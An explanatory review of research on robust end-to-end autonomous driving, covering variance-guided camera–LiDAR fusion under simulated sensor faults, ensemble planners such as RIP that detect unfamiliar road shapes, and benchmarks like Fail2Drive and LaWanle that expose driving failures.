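Tao, Jin and colleagues describe a complete driving network, VG-SAF, in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. It uses one front camera and a LiDAR. The network estimates the damage in each part of the sensor data and reduces the influence of damaged parts before it plans a path.

#### Simulated faults and a damage mask

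During training, software adds one of eight camera faults, such as mud, flare or motion blur, or one of five LiDAR faults, such as a blocked wedge of the view. Because the software creates the damage, it can record the location without human labels. It stores the location in a mask M, which is 0 for an untouched pixel, 1 for a destroyed one and a value in between for partial damage. The average of the mask is the fault's severity.

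#### A variance that rises with damage

One part of the network labels the camera image and estimates depth, and another uses LiDAR to map the road and detect vehicles. Each predicts a variance for every pixel or grid cell of its outputs. As with VTGNet, a variance trained only on errors would reflect how hard the scene is. On an empty road, even a badly damaged image might lead to few errors. Tao and colleagues therefore also train the variance towards a target that depends on the damage:

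V_target = V_clean × e^(αM)

V_clean is the variance that the network predicts for the undamaged copy of the same data. For most outputs, α is 3, so the target is 4.5 times V_clean where a pixel is half destroyed and 20 times V_clean where it is fully destroyed. For LiDAR vehicle detection, α is 4.6, and the target is at most about 100 times V_clean.

Despite its name, this variance is largely a learned estimate of how damaged the input is, not a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Nothing in the training target makes it rise on an unfamiliar road when the sensors are working properly.

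#### A gate for each cell

The software scales the variances so that different outputs are comparable, and adds them up for each sensor. The planner's feature grid is coarser than the variance maps, so each grid cell takes the highest variance in its area, v. The gate for that cell is

gate = e^(−ηv)

where η is a positive number that the network learns. With an invented η of 0.1, a clean cell with v = 1 gets a gate of 0.90, and a muddy cell with v = 20 gets 0.14.

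#### Dividing trust between the sensors

A second calculation compares the sensors as wholes. For each one, the software takes s, the value that a quarter of its cells fall below. The camera's share of the trust is

t_camera = e^(−κ_c s_c) / (e^(−κ_c s_c) + e^(−κ_l s_l))

where κ_c and κ_l are also learned, and LiDAR gets the rest. If mud affects a fifth of the camera's cells, s_c hardly changes, because most cells are still clean, so the gate handles the damage alone.

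The software then converts each share t to a weight of 0.15 + 0.7t, so neither sensor's weight falls below 0.15. If both κ values are 0.05, s_c is 1 and severe damage raises s_l to 30, LiDAR's share is 0.19 and its weight is 0.28, compared with 0.72 for the camera.

The software multiplies each feature by its cell's gate and its sensor's weight, averages the results over the whole grid, and passes them to the planner, which outputs four future positions. Because of the averaging, the planner never receives a map of the blind area. The gate can keep a muddy patch from distorting the plan, but it gives the planner no indication that a pedestrian might be hidden behind the mud.

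#### A warning for the whole trajectory

The network also outputs one number, W, for the uncertainty of the entire trajectory. If e is the average error of the planned positions, adding the errors in both coordinates, the training loss is

e/W + 2 log W

This is lowest when W = e/2, so W should grow with the typical planning error. The inputs to W include the highest cell variance from each sensor, so one badly damaged region can raise W. Tao and colleagues suggest passing W to a safety controller, but their driving tests did not include one, and they do not report a false-alarm rate.

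### The driving scores

The tests used the 36 routes of CARLA's Longest6 benchmark. The main baseline was TransFuser, an established network that exchanges information between its camera and LiDAR features at several stages. A simpler baseline, equal-weight fusion, gives both sensors the same fixed weight. The table shows mean driving scores over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Damaged sensor | Equal-weight fusion | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
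|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
| Both | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

VG-SAF outperforms TransFuser in all three conditions, but with only three runs, none of the differences is significant at the usual 5% level. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the differences are 1.9, 1.7 and 2.6 standard errors, below the threshold of 2.8. A real advantage is still likely because all three differences favor VG-SAF, though its size is uncertain.

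VG-SAF's driving was also far from safe. With a damaged camera, its average penalty factor was 0.51, worse than the 0.60 a car would get for hitting one vehicle on every route.

Tao and colleagues don't report any scores with clean sensors, so it is unknown how much the damage lowered performance. The closest comparison is the original study of *TransFuser* (2022), which used the same benchmark but different training runs. With clean sensors, TransFuser scored 47.3 ± 5.7, its camera-only version 37.3 ± 5.4, and an equal-weight fusion network 22.5 ± 3.7.

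These scores suggest that equal-weight fusion was already weak before any damage. TransFuser with a damaged LiDAR (36.4) also scored about the same as a similar network with no LiDAR. Tao and colleagues tested the camera-only network with a damaged camera but not with a working one, so it is unclear how much of VG-SAF's 44.9 with damaged LiDAR comes from the useful LiDAR data that remained.

It is also unclear how the competing networks were trained. Tao and colleagues write that all the networks had the same training data, but that could mean the same drives with or without the simulated faults. If TransFuser trained only on clean data, part of VG-SAF's lead may come from training with faults rather than from its gates. On the real street, training with faults raised the number of successful runs from one to 12.

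The comparison also leaves out other fusion methods designed for bad weather or sensor faults, including CrossFuser, MaskFuser, PolicyFuser and CAFuser. Tao and colleagues explain that a fair test would require training and evaluating all the methods the same way. Comparing against a TransFuser trained with sensor dropout and the same 13 faults would have been more practical and would have shown what the gates add.

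### Which part of the method helps

An ablation measured planning errors with parts of the weighting switched off. When both sensors had about 50% damage, the median error was about 1.3 m without gates or trust weights, 0.4 m with trust weights alone and 0.3 m with both. The reported ratios imply an error of nearly 0.7 m with gates alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing trust between whole sensors, although the argument for VG-SAF is that it treats damage cell by cell.

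The 1.3 m figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers seem to have turned off the weights in a trained network without retraining it. On clean data, the combined weight averages 0.50 for camera features and 0.25 for LiDAR features, so without weights the planner receives LiDAR features four times as strong as usual. That alone could cause errors. The ablation also measured planned positions, not driving scores.

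The table shows how the network responded to some of the more severe faults.

| Fault | Average severity | Variance relative to clean data | Change in that sensor's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera signal lost | 100% | 37.5 times | −0.11 |
| Mud or debris on the camera | 59% | 11.8 times | −0.02 |
| Camera colour shift | 11% | 1.1 times | 0.00 |
| LiDAR signal lost | 100% | 57.9 times | −0.47 |
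| Blocked wedge of LiDAR view | 64% | 37.7 times | −0.33 |

The weak response to the colour shift comes partly from the training target. At a severity of 11%, the target variance is only e^(3 × 0.11) = 1.39 times the clean value, so the network was trained to treat colour shifts as minor. That may be right for steering, since a full-strength white-balance error on the real street barely affected the camera network, and the car finished. But the street had no intersections, and a colour shift might matter more at a traffic light.

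Trust shifts much less when the camera fails than when LiDAR does, because LiDAR variance has a wider range. As damage to both sensors increased, the average weight on LiDAR features fell sharply while the weight on camera features rose. The two trust shares must add up to 1, so only the trajectory-level warning could indicate that neither sensor is reliable.

When a sensor's signal disappears completely, the gates have no good cells left to select, so Tao and colleagues recommend a separate check of sensor health or a fallback system.

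### Faults that leave no damaged pixels

Every fault in the driving tests was one of the 13 types used in training, though some were more severe, and the routes and random seeds were new. The ablation, however, used random and oval masks that didn't match any training fault.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a much wider catalogue of 94 simulated camera, LiDAR and radar faults, grouped by whether they arise from hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Real faults also include sensors that have shifted out of alignment or record at slightly different times.

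VG-SAF would probably miss a misaligned LiDAR. The points look normal but are in the wrong place, so a mask would have no visible damage to mark. The network also estimates each sensor's variance from that sensor's data alone, so a mismatch between camera and LiDAR wouldn't raise either variance.

Sensor misalignment can be serious. In the road experiment, a misaligned LiDAR still produced 84% of the normal detections on average, but the car failed at all three severities. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a misalignment of 2 degrees and 20 cm lowered BEVFusion's detection score from 69.2 to 46.8.

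### What extra sensors add

Software can give less weight to damaged data, but it can't recover something that no sensor measured. If mud hides a cyclist from the only camera pointing that way, even a perfect uncertainty estimate can at most make the car slow down.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, argues for redundancy. Its cars carry cameras, LiDAR and radar with overlapping views, so one type of sensor can compensate for another. LiDAR emits its own light and measures distance directly. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely unaffected by darkness and highly resistant to bad weather.

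Detection tests support the argument. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the best camera-only detector scored 5.7 in simulated snow, the best LiDAR-only detector scored 55.9, and MoME, which uses both sensors, scored 63.5. On real night scenes, the best camera-only detector scored 21.2 and the best detector using both sensors scored 45.1. The camera-only detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller today.

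Redundancy is most valuable when sensors fail independently. If a camera and a LiDAR are each unusable for one minute in 1,000 and fail independently, both would be unusable for only one minute in a million. Heavy snow can impair both at once, so the real figure is higher. LiDAR also cannot replace every function of a camera. Tao and colleagues' LiDAR-only network often ran red lights because it could not detect their colour.

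Tesla's main arguments for using cameras alone are that people drive by sight, roads are designed for vision, and cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, which also provides a lot of training data. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argued in 2025 that LiDAR and radar can reduce safety because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree.

Several results give this argument some support. In the original TransFuser tests, the simple fusion network scored 22.5 with clean sensors, compared with 37.3 for the camera-only version. An extra sensor can also become a new point of failure, as it did for the detectors that fell to 0.0 without LiDAR. But both problems depend on the software. TransFuser's better fusion scored 47.3, and training with missing sensors restored part of the lost detection score.

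Camera-only driving has also improved. The planner in *Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses only a front camera and had the best driving score in its comparison on the Bench2Drive benchmark, but those tests used clean simulated images. The strongest evidence on damaged cameras comes from the retrained network on the Passat, which drove through mud and glare on one familiar street at 20 km/h. In the nine poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the Teslas had no LiDAR to fall back on.

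## How do these systems behave on unfamiliar roads?

A driving network can fail even when every sensor works if the road is unlike anything in its training data. If the network detects that the road is unfamiliar, the car can slow down or request help. Detecting an unfamiliar road is a separate ability from driving it well. A network might drive through its first roundabout correctly without reporting high uncertainty, or report high uncertainty and still hit the kerb.

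Studies from 2020 and 2021 tested both abilities on ensembles that estimate epistemic uncertainty. The main 2026 tests measure only driving, mostly with planners that don't estimate this uncertainty.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos and colleagues built a planner called robust imitative planning (RIP) from an ensemble of autoregressive trajectory densities, which score how closely a plan resembles expert driving. Each of the K models trains on its own random resample of the recordings. As in other ensembles, disagreement is the sign of novelty, and RIP measures it by the variance of the models' scores:

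u(plan) = variance of log q₁(plan | scene), …, log q_K(plan | scene)

RIP also uses the ensemble to choose the plan, since a high variance doesn't determine where the car should go. It combines a plan's K scores into one number, adds a score for how well the plan reaches the goal, and searches for the plan with the highest total. The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the K scores, and the averaging rule uses their mean.

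Suppose a car that has trained only on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout. The table gives invented scores for three plans that reach the goal equally well.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight over the central island | 6 | −9 | −3 | −2 | −9 | 38 |
| B: round the island at normal speed | 4 | 5 | −3 | 2 | −3 | 12.7 |
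| C: round the island slowly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

A car that used only model 1 would choose plan A and drive over the island. The averaging rule chooses B because two of the models give it very high scores. The worst-case rule chooses C, the only plan that no model scores poorly.

The rule averages log densities, so one very low score can rule out a plan. If it averaged the densities themselves, the highest density would largely determine the choice. Plan A would then rank first with an average density of about 134, compared with 68 for B and 4 for C, because model 1's density of e⁶ ≈ 403 outweighs the low densities from the other models.

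As with any ensemble, neither rule helps if all the models make the same mistake. Under the worst-case rule, any single model can also rule out a plan, even if that model is badly trained. Filos and colleagues suggest less strict rules based on quantiles for such cases.

The way a planner searches for a trajectory also affects how well it handles unfamiliar roads. RIP adjusts a trajectory step by step to raise its score. The researchers also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 trajectories, which they compiled by grouping the expert's drives. The library made planning 20 times faster and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. VADv2's list is much longer but could still lack a suitable path for a new road.

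### New road shapes in simulation

To test RIP, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. Every model learned from CARLA's autopilot in a single town and was then tested on road shapes that the town lacks. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The single-model baseline is Rhinehart and colleagues' planner, which RIP builds on. The margins are standard errors.

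| Task | Drives per method | Single model | Averaging rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74% ± 11 | 84% ± 14 | 87% ± 14 |
| Hills | 40 | 70% ± 11 | 97.5% ± 8 | 87.5% ± 13 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% ± 9 | 38% ± 6 | 42% ± 6 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% ± 15 | 65% ± 23 | 63% ± 5 |

Both rules beat the single model in all four tasks, which is better evidence than any one of the differences. The worst-case rule's lead is 13 points on abnormal turns, or only 0.7 standard errors, and 22 points on roundabouts, or about 1.9 standard errors.

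The infraction counts are less clear. The average number of infractions per kilometre fell in every task with the worst-case rule, for example from 6.2 to 4.3 on roundabouts. With the averaging rule, it rose from 5.6 to 7.9 on abnormal turns, even though more drives succeeded. Those two averages have standard errors of 4.1 and 5.7, so the rise may be due to chance.

Adding more models doesn't help by itself. Filos and colleagues also tried a best-case rule, which uses the highest score in the ensemble and would choose plan A in the example. It succeeded in 6% of the roundabout drives, fewer than the single model. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving weight to the models' low scores.

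Better perception wouldn't have solved the problem either. One of the other planners in the test received the exact state of the scene from the simulator, yet it failed every roundabout drive and succeeded on only 3% of the abnormal turns. Its camera-based counterpart succeeded on 8% of CARNOVEL's roundabout drives and 0% of its abnormal turns, even though it had scored almost 100% on an earlier CARLA benchmark that trained it in the same town and tested it in a second one. A planner that does well in a new town can therefore still fail on new road shapes.

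RIP's results are an improvement, but its better rule still failed 29 of 50 roundabout drives. The task was also easier than real driving in one respect, because the researchers assumed that the car always knew its exact position. (The MIT network's plausible output at a roundabout in 2018 was a weaker test, since the car didn't have to drive round it.)

### Does disagreement show that a road is new?

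Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each model, they collected 50 scenes in which it crashed and recorded its uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They found that RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's score for its plan was not.

On an unfamiliar road, a single model's score is a poor guide to whether a plan is good, likely because the planner searches for plans that score highly and may find one even when the model is wrong. Scoring the same plan with other models can expose the mistake if their scores differ.

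The crash test doesn't directly measure whether RIP detects a new road, because every CARNOVEL road shape was new, including those the car handled without trouble. The alarm also uses only the variance of the plan the car chooses. In the roundabout example, the worst-case rule picks plan C, whose variance is 0.7, so the alarm wouldn't go off even though the models differ widely on plan A. That is reasonable if C is safe, but a low variance doesn't show that the road is familiar.

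A test on real driving data gave a much less encouraging result. *Shifts* (2021) used 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the technology company Yandex. The researchers adapted RIP to predict the paths of other vehicles over the next five seconds, not to control the car. They trained the models on scenes from Moscow without rain or snow and tested them on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow.

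For one version with five models, the average prediction error rose from 1.03 m in Moscow to 1.30 m in the new places. But the uncertainty barely distinguished scenes in the new places from those in Moscow. Across the versions tested, a random scene from the new places had a 51% to 53% chance of having higher uncertainty than a random Moscow scene, compared with 50% for guessing.

High uncertainty still marked predictions that were likely to be wrong, whether or not the city was new. The researchers replaced the predictions with the correct answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. The average was 0.26 m. Replacing them in random order would have given 0.54 m, half of the overall error of 1.08 m.

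*Shifts* suggests that aleatoric uncertainty was high everywhere, which would hide the effect of a new place. For example, nobody can be sure whether the car ahead will turn in either Moscow or Ann Arbor. Many scenes in a new city are also ordinary, so a good detector shouldn't flag them all. A warning that a prediction is probably wrong may be more useful to a controller than a warning that the city is new.

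### Asking an expert for help

Filos and colleagues also built an adaptive version, AdaRIP, which is meant to improve the car's driving when it detects an unfamiliar situation. If the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold, AdaRIP requests a trajectory from an expert. The car follows it, and the software stores it as a new training example and updates the models during the drive. The researchers set the threshold using separate data to limit how many dangerous situations the system would miss.

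In the tests, CARLA's autopilot was the expert. On the tasks where RIP had performed worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. But an autopilot responds immediately, and a human might not take over until the car was already in a roundabout.

AdaRIP is also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. After adapting to several roundabouts, it might drive worse at crossroads it used to handle. Filos and colleagues did not solve this problem or the method's potential need for many demonstrations.

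### Familiar routes with one change

CARLA's usual benchmarks test models on the same kinds of scenario they trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same place and traffic but one deliberate change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes cover 17 new types of scenario.

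All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes, and their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. TransFuser++, for example, dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene still succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, from 85% to 58%. This planner receives exact object positions from the simulator, but as in CARNOVEL, accurate perception didn't prevent the failures.

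The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. For the four strongest models, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into one measure that is low if either is low. This measure fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when it had to do something unusual, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

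PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at one type of construction site but 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones, even though a large warning sign still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. The models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a cone or a sign rather than a blocked road.

In the most extreme test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores dropped from about 100 to 0. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though its LiDAR can detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

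These results are almost entirely about driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't mention an uncertainty estimate when they describe the seven models, and the benchmark doesn't score warnings. The researchers did find that in confusing situations, the models tended to keep driving in their lane when they should have stopped or waited.

An uncertainty-aware planner such as EnDfuser, which has a braking rule, might do better. But the test didn't include EnDfuser, and all its sampled plans might go through the printed wall.

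### Ordinary turns and unfamiliar positions

A car can also get into an unfamiliar situation on an ordinary road through its own small errors. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 269 left and right turns of about 90 degrees at crossroads and T-junctions. The turns were drawn from three photorealistic simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, whose scenes are reconstructed from recorded drives. A turn counted as a failure if, for example, the car left the road, missed the turn or stalled.

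Six released models passed an average of 36% of the turns. WA-JEPA had the best single result, 68% on HUGSIM, but passed only 9% on AlpaSim. The garage model had the highest average across the three simulators, about 49%. Replays of the original human drives passed 88% to 100%.

Four of the models also have NAVSIM results, where they succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns under a stricter rule. Overall scores show the same gap. DrivoR, one of the four, scored 93.7 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.6 for the human driver. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, reports that DrivoR scored only 0.349 out of 1 on AlpaSim.

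The gap arises because NAVSIM's plans start at or near positions the human driver reached, so the model's own errors don't build up. When garage planned from the human's recorded positions on AlpaSim turns, its path was more than a metre off on 2% to 3% of the frames inside a junction. The share rose to 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. Since garage could plan the turns from the human's positions, the road itself wasn't the main problem.

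Small errors in heading caused more failures than small errors in position. Gao and colleagues tested the models on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. In the direction that caused more failures, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

The researchers also rotated each plan from the failed turns to correct the car's heading error. This rescued 7 of garage's 10 failed turns on AlpaSim, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued none. The correction used the human driver's path, which a real car wouldn't have, so it explains the failures but can't prevent them.

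None of the six models is presented as estimating epistemic uncertainty. DrivoR proposes 64 plans and WA-JEPA starts from random noise, so both could show a spread of options, but their pass rates don't show whether that spread grew before a failure. This kind of problem may be hard to notice because a view rotated by 4 degrees still shows an ordinary junction, so a detector for unusual images would probably miss the rotation.

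Training on such positions worked better than relying on the model to recover. The researchers started with the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that isn't designed for turns at junctions. Training on human drives raised the model's pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. They then let the model drive in AlpaSim's training scenes and trained it on paths back to the lane from the positions it reached, which raised the pass rate to 76%. Software with access to the map supplied these paths. Together, the two stages also raised the pass rate from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the researchers used neither simulator in training.

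This resembles AdaRIP, since a teacher corrects the model in situations that its own driving led to. But the corrections happen before the car goes on the road, and they don't depend on the model detecting that it needs help. Gao and colleagues explain in *Lao Siji* that, to guard against forgetting, each round of training starts again from the original weights and uses all the examples collected so far. Some examples also train the network to reproduce the original model's plans.

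### Unseen ground in mines

*UnsDrive* presents a planner designed for places like open-pit mines, where roads have no lane markings and change as digging continues. Slopes and piles of rock also hide much of the ground. The planner scores blocked and unknown ground separately.

The software divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and traces the LiDAR beams through them over the last N sweeps. If the beams reached a cell in n of those sweeps, its visibility is V = n/N, and the probability that it is unknown is 1 − V. A camera-based network estimates probabilities for what each cell contains, and the software multiplies them by V.

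Suppose the beams reached a cell in two of five sweeps, and the network gives a 10% probability of an obstacle. The obstacle probability becomes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 and the unknown probability is 0.6. During training, the planner receives a penalty for crossing cells where the risk is above a set tolerance:

risk = P(obstacle) + α × P(unknown)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the risk for this cell is 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. A fully visible cell with the same camera estimate has a risk of only 0.10.

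In closed-loop tests in a mine simulator, UnsDrive completed 68.6% of its drives, compared with 53.1% for DiffusionDrive. A version of UnsDrive that did not account for unknown ground completed 55.1%. Giving the planner information about unknown cells raised this to 63.9%, adding the training penalty raised it to 65.6%, and using the unknown cells to choose between candidate plans raised it to the full 68.6%.

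These results show better driving when much of the ground is hidden. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads, because UnsDrive learned from data collected in the same simulator. "Unknown" here also means hidden from view, so a strange machine in plain sight has a visibility of 1 and an unknown probability of 0, even if the network has never seen anything like it.

This purely geometric measure might still catch some mistakes that a learned uncertainty estimate would miss. The camera network might mistake the photograph on *Fail2Drive*'s printed wall for open road, but no LiDAR beam would reach the ground behind the wall. UnsDrive would mark that ground as unknown and penalise a plan that went through the wall. No one has tested whether the penalty would be large enough to stop the vehicle.
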